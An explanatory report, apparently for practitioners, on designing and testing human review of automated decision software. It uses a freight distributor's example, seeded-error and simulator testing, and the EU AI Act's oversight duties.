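The dispatcher's review of 1,000 decisions a week would earn no credit under these rules. She has no way to tell which ten are wrong, she relies on the planning software's own data, and she has one minute per decision. Engineers' estimate that operators stop nine errors in ten applies only when the conditions are met, so a company whose reviews don't meet them can't rely on it.

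The distributor could get closer to a real layer of protection by putting a thermometer with its own connection in the trailer, set to raise an alarm an hour before the food becomes unsafe. The written response would require a dispatcher to send the trailer to the nearest cold store that answers the phone within half an hour of the alarm. Following Bridges, the alarm should go to someone other than the person who approved the reroute.

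The engineers' rules barely cover intentions. It is reasonable to assume that an operator wants to prevent an explosion, especially if she is standing near the tank. It is less safe to assume that a dispatcher has the same motivation when he is a hundred miles from the trailer and has a target for on-time deliveries. Sterz and colleagues cover motives but don't include independence in their conditions, so an organisation needs both their list and the engineers' rules.

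### Information from outside the software

The most promising design measure is to give reviewers a source of facts that the software doesn't use. The American car-parts buyers improved profits on new products, probably because they talked to suppliers. Swain and Guttmann expected a checker who takes her own measurement to miss far fewer errors than one who makes a routine check. The operator who dipped the tank also had outside information, but her company overestimated how much a second person adds.

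Getting outside information takes time, and the information can be wrong. The warehouse manager who says the cold store is fine may be reading the same faulty sensor as the software. People also overreact to new information, like the planner who lowered her forecast too far. If the same kind of call often yields useful facts, the distributor should feed those facts into the software so the dispatcher can ask about something else.

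### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the software's proposal before judging a case tends to notice evidence that supports it. Sterz and colleagues describe two remedies. The system can make her think about the case for a while before she decides, or withhold its answer until she has recorded her own.

There is decent experimental support for this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it than when they received it immediately with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. Staff in a real office might find ways round such designs, for instance by typing any warehouse name to reveal the proposal.

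Recording a judgement first also takes nearly as long as doing the job without the software, and it protects only against the influence of the software's answer. A dispatcher who studies the same incorrect temperature record will still choose the northern warehouse on her own.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are the most popular measure but have some of the least consistent evidence. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well a person and an AI performed together compared with the better of the two alone.

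However, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations did help when they made a hard answer much easier to check. Participants solved mazes with a simulated AI, so a good explanation could save them a lot of work. The dispatcher would learn little from "chosen for lowest total cost", but "Last temperature reading: yesterday, 5:40 a.m." would give her a reason to phone.

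Uncertainty displays can direct attention to the right cases, but only where the software detects its own uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called *conformal prediction*, in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the software acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all the options. But the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate the software. If a cold store had worked every day for three years, a reroute to it would probably produce a set with one member, so nobody would see the reroute on the morning the store broke down.

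### The right to refuse

Baek and colleagues' ordering games suggest that authority matters, since people improved on the model when they had the final say but not when they could only offer occasional guidance. But the buyers in the car-parts trial had plenty of authority, and their overrides reduced profits overall. Protecting the right to refuse makes sense only for decisions where the reviewer is likely to know something useful.

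How people must go about rejecting an output matters as much as their right to reject it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through if they can't think of a good justification. A dispatcher who has heard only a vague rumour about a cold store is in this position. But abolishing reports would lose the benefit that Skitka and colleagues found when students had to answer for their accuracy. A fairer rule would require reasons for a sample of approvals as well as rejections, so that neither choice is easier.

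The distributor could also let her put a reroute on hold without proposing an alternative. She would then need only enough evidence to justify a phone call, and a colleague could find another warehouse. A delay does little harm to tinned tomatoes but can ruin a chilled load that is warming up, so the hold should expire after a set time and the decision should pass to someone who must make it.

### Oversight as work

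In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what it is like to oversee AI. They ran four workshops, each with three people who had marked university work in psychology or computer science. An AI model had already marked 82 answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its marks, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them began by marking every answer again and comparing the results, because they knew how to mark and the sheets looked like ordinary marking. They soon found this inefficient, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Some then checked only a selection, such as answers with full or zero marks, or students who might have failed because of an AI mistake. Others chose answers that were easy or fun to check, which is understandable, but the worst errors are unlikely to be in those answers.

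One participant who took marks away felt bad about harming students. Another looked for students who had failed unfairly and found the work more satisfying. A team of reviewers like the second might enjoy the job but miss most of the marks that were too generous.

The participants then designed their own screens. Every design let users sort or group the answers, and one participant wanted to start with the ones the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task, because they thought the choice would tempt them back into marking. This is sensible for exam papers, which can wait, but in a dispatch office it would turn a validator into a supervisor, and the trailer would go north if she did nothing.

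Faas and colleagues draw twelve points for designers to consider from the results, including varied skills, a clear role, feedback on what an intervention achieved, contact with colleagues and a manageable workload. They base these partly on an established psychological model of good work. But they didn't measure how many marking errors participants found, and their sample was small, with twelve people aged 20 to 32. The study is good evidence that checking can be an unpleasant job, but much weaker evidence that a better screen would help people catch more errors.

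### Varied work and rotation

Boredom can make reviewers reject sound decisions as well as miss errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system just to feel needed. Mixing review with other work, such as calling warehouses or planning difficult loads, should help and would also keep the dispatcher in touch with people who have relevant information.

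Research on attention gives rotation a plausible basis, and European aviation security rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of viewing X-ray images at a time. Direct tests in freight or control rooms are hard to find. The anecdotal evidence from Marshall is mixed. One shift accepted the wrong explanation it inherited, but an operator on the next shift questioned it. A dispatcher who changes region every month would also bring fresh eyes, but she would never get to know the manager of the northern warehouse.

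### Practice with the automation off

Planning some loads by hand should slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, and it may also make people better monitors. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks. Those who took over the engine task for ten minutes midway through noticed more of the automation's later failures than those who only watched.

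Ten minutes in a laboratory can't show how long the benefit would last in a real job. People working manually will also make mistakes that the software would have avoided. The distributor could limit the harm from these mistakes by having each dispatcher plan tinned and dry goods by hand one morning a month. That would keep her general planning skills fresh, but she would need a simulation to practise handling chilled food in an emergency. Sterz and colleagues add that people may learn to spot a system's errors by encountering some in training, though they acknowledge that results across studies are inconsistent.

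### Which decisions deserve a person?

Most of these measures take time. A distributor with 1,000 decisions and 1,000 minutes to check them could spend 20 minutes each on only 50, so it has to choose which 50 to check.

Three properties matter most. *Consequence* is how much harm an error would do. *Reversibility* is whether somebody would notice the error and could undo it before the harm occurs. *Novelty* is how far the case differs from those in which the software has proved reliable. They fit into an estimate of what one review is worth:

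Value of a review = p·d·M − (1 − p)·f·R − w

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and M is the harm an uncaught error would still do after any later correction. The second term covers sound decisions, where f is the share she wrongly rejects and R is the loss from each wrong rejection. The value of her time is w. Serious or irreversible consequences raise M, and novelty raises p.

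The consequence of an error is usually the easiest factor to judge in advance, though a small error can be serious if the software repeats it in every order. An error can be reversed only for a limited time. For example, a planner can cancel an order for surplus pallets only if someone notices the mistake before the supplier ships it.

Novel situations are the hardest to flag for human review because the software may not recognise them as new. The northern warehouse, for example, looks entirely familiar in the data. Sorting decisions by plain facts is therefore safer than sorting them by the software's confidence. The distributor might have a person check every chilled load that changes destination, every order to a supplier it has used for less than three months, and every change to a planning rule. Staff will learn what triggers a review, so someone should check whether they have started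 splitting large orders to avoid one.

### The distributor's week, rearranged

Suppose the distributor sorts its decisions well, so that the 50 consequential ones contain six of the week's ten errors. The reviewer checks only those 50 and never sees the other 950. She spends 20 minutes on each, which leaves time for a five-minute call to a warehouse. Assume she now catches 90% of the errors she reviews and still wrongly rejects 5% of the sound decisions.

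Suppose that each of the six consequential errors would cost £450 and each of the other four £75, which keeps the average at the earlier £300. A wrong rejection still costs £20, and her time still costs £400 a week.

| | All 1,000 decisions, 1 minute each | 50 decisions, 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential errors caught, of 6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Other errors caught, of 4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| All errors let through | 3 | 4.6 |
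| Sound decisions wrongly rejected | 49.5 | 2.2 |
| Weekly benefit after her time | £710 | £1,986 |

She catches about five errors instead of seven, and the distributor is nearly £1,300 a week better off. A manager who counted only the errors caught would have rejected the new arrangement.

Most of the gain comes from no longer checking routine decisions. Under the old arrangement, her one-minute checks on the 50 consequential decisions were worth about £1,830 a week, while her checks on the other 950 lost about £1,120, mainly because she wrongly rejected some of them. Spending an extra 19 minutes on each of the 50 costs £380 in total and saves £540, a net gain of only £160.

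The new arrangement is better only if the errors she no longer sees are cheap or reversible. Let C be the average cost of a consequential error and U the average cost of an error among the unreviewed decisions. Compared with before, she catches 1.2 more of the first and 2.8 fewer of the second, and makes about 47.3 fewer wrong rejections. The distributor therefore gains only if:

2.8U < 1.2C + 47.3R

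With C at £450 and R at £20, U must be below about £530. If wrong rejections cost nothing, U must be below about £190. A surplus order that would waste £800 can still pass this test if a warehouse usually notices the surplus the next day and sends it back for £40.

Suppose one of the four unreviewed errors is a £5,000 lorry-load of chilled food that was missorted because somebody entered it as dry goods. The old reviewer had a 70% chance of stopping it, whereas the new one has no chance. One such error about every three weeks would cancel the whole advantage. Reviewing 50 decisions chosen at random would be even worse, because they would contain only one error every two weeks on average, which wouldn't cover the cost of the reviewer's time.

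The 90% is an assumption that the distributor would have to test. There is reason to expect some improvement on 70%, because about one in eight of the decisions she sees is now wrong, compared with one in a hundred before, and people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. The rest of the improvement would have to come from her phone calls. But even if she still caught only 70%, the distributor would be about £740 a week better off than under the old arrangement.

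The 50 decisions also won't arrive evenly through the week. Ten chilled loads might reach her within an hour if a motorway closes. At 20 minutes each, the last would wait three hours for her to begin. She therefore needs a colleague to call on, or a rule that sends some of the trailers to a working cold store without her review.

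## How can an organisation test its human oversight?

The distributor's new arrangement is worth £1,986 a week only if the reviewer catches 90% of the errors among her 50 decisions, and nobody has measured how many she catches. Testing the planning software won't show this. Even if the vendor proves that the software is right 99% of the time, the reviewer could be stopping most of its errors or approving everything.

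The distributor has to test the reviewer and the software together, because her attention depends on how often the software is wrong and on what it shows her.

### Rehearsing failures in a simulator

The nuclear industry has a well-developed method for this, called *integrated system validation*. It tests equipment, software, procedures and operators as a single system. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), in *Integrated System Validation*, set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The current version is in NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), also known as NUREG-0711, which asks a company to work through roughly these steps:

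1. Choose the situations. They should include routine work, failed instruments and accidents, as well as conditions in which people do badly, such as tiredness or a burst of signals after a quiet spell. The company shouldn't favour scenarios that it expects crews to pass or that are easy to stage.
2. Write out each scenario in full, including the starting conditions, the failures and the point at which it ends. Test staff play colleagues outside the control room, so they need a script for the questions operators are likely to ask by phone.
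3. Set the pass criteria in advance. The company must say which measurements decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result.
4. Build a realistic simulator, with the noise and delays of the real plant. It should include controls that the scenario doesn't need, because they could affect how operators use the others.
5. Recruit ordinary licensed operators, not engineers, instructors or the best crews. Train them until their performance is stable, but never on the test scenarios.
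6. Try out the test on other people, then run it with a team that had no part in the design. Every crew gets a similar mix of scenarios and the same briefing.
7. Analyse the results with a margin for error, since performance in the plant may vary more than in the test. The company must resolve any failure on a pass criterion before the design is accepted.

One of the hard cases in the guidance is a leaking tube in a steam generator when the radiation monitors have failed. Without the monitors, operators lose the clearest sign of the leak and are left with small pressure changes that could have other causes. They have to work out the cause without a procedure that names it, much as Enbridge's staff had to at Marshall.

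The distributor could run a small version of this test in an afternoon. A dispatcher would use a copy of the planning software, which would send her ten chilled loads within an hour because of a simulated motorway closure. In the simulation, the northern cold store would be out of order, but a colleague playing the warehouse manager would tell her only if she rang. The distributor might decide beforehand that she passes if no load goes to the broken store and no food spoils while waiting for her decision.

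### What NuScale's test showed

NuScale, an American reactor designer, wanted six licensed operators to run 12 reactors from one control room. The standard rules would have required 30 per shift, according to *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies* (Tovar and Bowman, 2020), a presentation by two NuScale managers. In an early trial in 2016, two crews each went through three demanding scenarios, and the regulator audited one of the trial's two weeks, NEI Magazine reports. For the full validation, NuScale gave three crews nine weeks of lectures and ten weeks of simulator training, then tested them with 12 scenarios.

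*Human Factors Engineering*, an evaluation by the regulator, the NRC, shows how much judgement such a test still requires. Some of NuScale's observers had worked on the design, although the guidance says they shouldn't have. The NRC accepted this because the reactor was the first of its kind, and people who knew the design could better recognise when it didn't work as intended. NuScale also used independent observers, kept a record of their comments and set objective criteria for the most serious problems. Disagreements between observers would go to NuScale's own senior management, which is a weaker safeguard.

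After the test, NuScale did not change the division of work between operators and automation. That could mean the division was sound, or that the scenarios weren't demanding enough to reveal any problems.

A simulator also leaves out some of the pressures that turn review into a formality. NRC notes that participants may try harder because they know someone is watching, and that a test may lack the usual conflict between safety and productivity. A dispatcher in a simulator, for example, has no backlog to clear by Friday. The test can show which problems she is able to catch, but she may miss some of them in an ordinary week.

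### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airports test screeners during ordinary work with *seeded errors*, known errors that an organisation places among real cases. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine immediately shows her whether it inserted the image. If it did, she has to examine the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

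Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport. The machines planted an image in 2.9% of bags, which gave nearly 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners. The researchers compared these results with those of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags.

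Screeners who detected more of the planted images also did better on covert tests. When a screener's detection rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher. However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. In an earlier study at another airport, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. So planted images can help show which screeners are better, or whether they are improving, but Buser and colleagues warn that someone who finds 90% of them probably won't find 90% of real threats.

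The average score for planted images rose over the four years to more than 90%. Screeners may have become more skilful or learned to recognise the images, and the data can't show which. A distributor that reused the same 20 false reroutes would have this problem much sooner.

Seeding also changes what it measures, because planted images are partly meant to make threats less rare, so that screeners miss fewer of them. If the distributor added 30 seeded errors to its original 1,000 decisions, the share of wrong decisions would rise from 1% to almost 4%, which might well make the reviewer more alert. In the new arrangement, about 12% of the decisions she reviews are already wrong, so two more errors a week would make little difference.

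Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners with and without planted images, so their study can't show how large this benefit is. But if seeding does improve attention, an organisation can't run it for a month, record a good score and then stop, because the score would apply only while the seeding continued.

### How to seed an error safely

The safest way to seed a freight plan is to add a false proposal and leave the real ones unchanged. The distributor could copy an old reroute, change one fact and attach it to a trailer number that doesn't exist. If the dispatcher approves the proposal, the software shows her a notice that it was a test and sends nothing to a driver. As a second barrier, the program that instructs drivers should keep its own list of real trailers and reject orders for any others. Staff should test both barriers with a harmless order before they seed anything dangerous.

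A false proposal tests the dispatcher only on errors she could discover. If the screen shows a normal temperature and the warehouse manager says his cold store is working, she is right to approve the proposal. To test whether she would find out about a breakdown, the distributor needs the manager's help. If she rang about the test trailer, he would say that the store was broken, then tell her it was a test before she diverted any real loads.

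Seeding is more dangerous in a grid control room, because an engineer who sees a false overload may phone a power station as well as respond to the software, and may miss a real overload while doing so. A grid company should therefore run the test on a separate workstation that shows a recorded state of the grid and has no connection to the switches, while a colleague watches the live grid. The engineer will probably guess that it is a test, so it will be more like a simulator exercise than an airport's planted images.

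A company can test its remote assistants by replaying a recorded request with a known answer. A picture of a school bus with its stop arms out would be an obvious choice after the Austin case. No car would act on the reply. To avoid making real cars wait longer, the company would have to run the test when it had assistants to spare, so it wouldn't learn how they perform when they are busiest.

People must also treat every suspected error as real until the system tells them otherwise. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who only see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine says it planted nothing. Partly for this reason, they also recommend frequent covert tests.

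### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the reviewer catches every one of n seeded errors. If her true miss rate is m, and each seeded error is an independent test, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If she catches all 30 seeded errors, her miss rate is probably below about 10%. To support a claim that it is below 1%, she would need to catch 300 out of 300. At two seeded errors a week, the distributor would need 15 weeks for the first test and nearly three years for the second.

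The same formula applies to simulator tests. If all three of NuScale's crews had completed all 12 scenarios without a failure, those 36 successes would have ruled out only failure rates above about 8%. Even that overstates what the tests would have shown, because 12 runs by one crew provide less evidence than single runs by 12 crews.

Now suppose the reviewer catches 27 of the 30. This matches the 90% the distributor assumed, but her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. She would have about a 2% chance of catching 27 or more if her true rate were 73%, and about a 2% chance of catching 27 or fewer if it were 98%.

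That range is wide, but it may be narrow enough for this decision. Using the earlier costs, the new arrangement would be worth about £1,530 a week at 73% and £2,200 at 98%, compared with £710 for the old one. The 30 tests would take ten hours of her time, or £240, so they are good value if the seeded errors resemble the real ones.

They are much less useful for ranking staff. A colleague who caught 24 of 30 could have a true rate between 61% and 92%, which overlaps with the first reviewer's range. At the airport, it took roughly 100 planted images per screener to reach a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. In the last six months, when most screeners scored very highly, it would have taken 189. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) similarly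 recommends pooling a large amount of data and using many representative threat images.

If a bad score can send someone for retraining, Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. The following formula, known as the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability r₂ of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

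Going from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a k of about 3.9, so 100 images become nearly 390. At two seeded errors a week, a dispatcher would need more than three years to reach that number. The distributor should use the test results to improve the job and leave them out of the dispatcher's appraisal.

An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. With 27 successes, the reviewer might have caught all 20 wrong addresses but only seven of the ten broken cold stores, which are the errors that spoil food. The reviewer's true detection rate for broken cold stores could then be as low as 35%. The distributor should decide which kind of error matters most and seed enough of that kind.

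### Catching more errors by rejecting everything

A reviewer can raise her score on seeded errors just by becoming more suspicious. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a *signal detection* task, in which a person gathers evidence and intervenes once there is enough. A reviewer who starts to intervene on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also reject more sound decisions, without getting any better at telling them apart.

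In the standard model of such tasks, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound decisions could catch 85% of errors by lowering her threshold for rejection, but she would then wrongly reject about 13% of sound decisions. A manager who looked only at seeded errors would think she had improved, even though under the distributor's old arrangement the change would turn a gain of £710 a week into a loss of about £400.

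The airport data have this gap too. The machines recorded how many bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a tray, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate of false alarms. A distributor can estimate its own rate by having someone investigate a sample of the rejected plans.

### Cheaper measures

Most organisations already collect figures that seem to describe their oversight. These figures can help show where to investigate, but each is easy to misread.

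| Measure | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A sudden change in the software or the reviewer | A rise may mean worse software or a more suspicious reviewer |
| Share of overrides later judged right | Needless rejections | It leaves out every error she approved |
| Time per case | Approvals too fast to include a real check | A long time may mean that she left the screen open |
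| Response time in a surge | The point at which a queue forms | Fast answers may be wrong |
| Drill with the automation off | Whether staff can take over | Planning a load well is a different skill from spotting a bad plan |

The share of overrides judged right doesn't count the errors a reviewer approves, so someone who rejected one glaring error a week and approved everything else would score 100%. It is probably still the most tempting measure, because it looks like a measure of accuracy. The reviewer would score about 71% in the new arrangement, compared with 12% in the old one.

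The choice of judge also matters, because a manager who checks a rejected reroute against the software's temperature record may conclude that the dispatcher was wrong about the cold store. The distributor shouldn't experiment with chilled food, but where a mistake would do little harm, it could carry out a random sample of the rejected plans and see what happened, as the car-parts retailer did when it ignored its buyers' overrides in some stores.

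A surge test should record the longest wait as well as the average, and include some seeded errors to test whether accuracy falls as the queue grows. Waymo's average response time of a few seconds did not predict its response times on the evening of the San Francisco blackout. Drills with the automation off can also mislead if managers announce them in advance and hold them on quiet days with a full staff, because a real failure might come on a Sunday night when one dispatcher is on duty.

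### Running the software in parallel

Before the software goes live, an organisation can run it without carrying out its decisions. Dispatchers plan the loads as usual, without seeing the software's proposals, and the organisation compares the two sets of plans afterwards. This gives it one baseline for people alone and another for the software alone.

An organisation needs to compare its human-supervised system with both people working alone and the software working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI tend to outperform people alone, but not whichever of the two performs better alone. A distributor that compared its new arrangement only with manual planning could therefore report a success while its reviewer was making the software's decisions worse.

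Suppose the dispatchers and the software disagree on 80 of 1,000 decisions. A senior planner could investigate those 80, ringing warehouses where necessary. She should also check a random sample of the other 920, because a dispatcher and the software can agree on a bad plan when both rely on the same broken sensor.

A parallel run cannot show how the software's plans would have turned out, because nobody carries them out and each decision affects the next. If the software had sent a trailer north on Monday, the northern warehouse would have had less space on Tuesday. The run also cannot reveal automation bias, because the dispatchers never see the software's proposals. The distributor would still need to test the dispatchers with seeded errors after the launch.

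### Writing down who checks what

A test is hard to design if nobody has written down what the reviewer is supposed to catch. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting this. It first describes the task and the people and software that perform it, then the oversight, and finally the steps a reviewer takes. An organisation repeats the parts on oversight for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. For the dispatcher's real-time review, an abridged version might look like this:

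| Part of the template | The distributor's entry |
|---|---|
| Task and its risks | Reroute chilled loads; food may spoil or arrive late |
| AI system and known failures | Planning software; relies on temperature data that may be out of date |
| Users and organisation | Drivers follow the route; the planning manager sets the rules |
| Goal of oversight | Stop loads from going to a warehouse that can't store them |
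| Oversight technology and its failures | Review screen and phone list; phone numbers may be wrong |
| Oversight personnel and authority | Duty dispatcher, who can hold or reject any reroute |
| Oversight organisation | A second dispatcher takes over when more than three loads are waiting |
| Monitor | Every chilled load that changes destination |
| Assess risk | Ring the warehouse; check how long the food will stay cold |
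| Decide | Reject unless the warehouse confirms that it has working cold storage |
| Intervene | Hold the load, choose another store and report the faulty data |

An organisation can turn each entry into a test. For example, if the dispatcher is supposed to ring the warehouse, the distributor can plant an error that only a phone call would reveal.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other, as the operators and analysts did at Marshall. The researchers tested whether the template was practical and useful, but did not test whether people who used it caught more errors.

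Their account of monitoring also helps to explain why a reviewer missed a problem. She may not have had the relevant information, may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and misunderstood it. If she missed a broken cold store because the phone number was wrong, the distributor should correct the number, since retraining her would not help.

### What have operators published?

Some results of such tests are public. The airport study reports detection rates for working staff, although it doesn't name the airport. NuScale and its regulator have published descriptions of the reactor test. However, NuScale is a reactor designer, and its presentation gives the outcome but not the number of mistakes the crews made. Aurora and May Mobility have published no error rates for their remote assistants.

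Two British projects may lead to better evidence on infrastructure. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on indicators of how AI affects essential services. The project studies energy and water in detail, and food and telecommunications more briefly. Its indicators will cover how much a sector depends on AI, what could make that dependence fragile (including loss of staff skills and reliance on a few suppliers), and how well developed the safeguards are.

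The project is still under way and has not reported findings. A regulator could use its indicators to see that several water companies depend on the same software, which no single company's test would reveal. But a company can have mature safeguards on paper while its reviewers miss half the errors, so the indicators would be more informative if they included results from seeded-error or simulator tests.

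techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from a trade association for technology companies, calls for continuous checks in place of one-off assessments. This suits human oversight well, because a new version of the software or a change of staff can make last year's test obsolete. techUK also wants government and industry to agree on criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards, to monitor outcomes, and to include AI in existing systems for reporting incidents.

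Most infrastructure organisations buy their AI, so techUK sees the purchase as a good moment to ask for evidence. It also wants suppliers to reuse that evidence with several buyers, which would save money. Reuse is reasonable for tests of the software but much riskier for tests of human review, since the supplier may have tested well-rested staff with 20 minutes per decision, while the buyer plans to give its own staff one minute. A buyer can reuse the supplier's scenarios and seeded errors, but it has to run them with its own dispatchers at their normal workload.

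## What do laws and regulators require?

A law could require the distributor to have a dispatcher present to review its planning software's output. It could also require that she be trained and rested, or that the distributor prove, with seeded errors or a simulator, that she catches mistakes. An inspector can check her presence by visiting and her competence by reading her training records, but only test results can show whether her review works. Most rules for autonomous systems cover presence and competence, but very few require proof that the review catches mistakes.

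### What the EU's AI Act asks of each side

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its reviewers to:

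- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The deployer's main duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If following the instructions may create a serious risk, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Within these duties, it is free to organise its own staff.

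These duties cover two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The power to override gives a reviewer causal power, and the duties on understanding and training give her epistemic access. "Support" might include rest and a manageable workload, which would help with the third condition, self-control, but neither article mentions shift lengths or time per decision. Neither article covers the fourth condition, the reviewer's motives, so a company could formally comply with both while paying its reviewers by the number of cases they clear.

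The duty on automation bias is also rather weak, because it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias. In a study by Skitka and colleagues, students followed a mistaken computer even though they knew their gauges were reliable.

The word "effectively" raises the question of whether anyone must prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways authorities might test compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Authorities can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but they need an experiment to find out whether reviewers press it in time.

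Other parts of the Act make a checklist more likely for infrastructure. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics they have set in advance, but the Act doesn't clearly require those tests to include the deployer's own reviewers. For infrastructure systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. Specified infrastructure systems are also exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment, according to Taylor Wessing, a law firm. That assessment would have required some deployers to describe their oversight measures before first use.

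Article 14 sets a fixed number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Separate confirmation is useful because a second checker adds little when she relies on the first.

### Which systems are high-risk?

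The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include AI that serves as a *safety component* in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A program that forecasts a water company's electricity bill would not qualify, since its failure wouldn't directly endanger anyone.

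Decision-support tools are harder to classify. Suppose a program suggests switching actions to a grid engineer, who chooses among them. If a bad suggestion could lead to a dangerous overload, the program looks like a safety component. But the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for a human decision. A provider might claim this exemption because an engineer makes the final choice, but her choice is not a safeguard if she reviews the suggestions in name only.

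Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be open to human oversight, does not directly apply to most vehicles, including driverless trucks. The EU already approves cars, trucks, trains, aircraft and ship equipment under separate laws, and the Act mostly leaves them to those laws, which avoids two sets of approvals for one vehicle. The Commission must still take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The 2026 amendment to the Act also changed the EU's aviation and machinery regulations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), so makers of drones and warehouse robots have to read those regulations too.

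Ordinary logistics planning is probably outside the high-risk rules. Annex III doesn't list food distribution, so if the distributor operated in the EU, its software could send chilled loads to a broken cold store and still not count as a high-risk system. The distributor would still be responsible under food-safety law for what it sold. But Annex III does include systems that allocate work based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, so a program that gave the best routes to the fastest drivers could be high-risk.

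### When the EU rules apply

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 applies to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must eventually comply.

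The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025. Their programme includes a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which could define "effectively" in terms that an inspector can test.

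The guidelines are also incomplete. At about the time of the Omnibus, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) lists others still to come, including some on risk management and quality management. For a grid company buying decision-support software now, the classification guidelines matter most, because they may determine whether Article 14 applies.

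### Pipelines and power grids

Older control-room rules are more specific than the AI Act, although their drafters weren't thinking about AI. The US pipeline regulator adopted such rules in December 2009 but gave companies until 2011 to write their procedures, so the deadline hadn't arrived when Enbridge's pipeline broke at Marshall in July 2010.

The rules cover four matters that often decide whether a control-room check works:

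- **Alarms.** Every month, the company must look for safety alarms that staff have switched off or that have sounded falsely. Every year, it must check the alarm settings and whether each controller has enough time to analyse and react to alarms.
- **Fatigue.** Schedules must leave enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and the company must set a limit on working hours.
- **Training.** Controllers must practise recognising abnormal conditions, in a simulator or a tabletop exercise.
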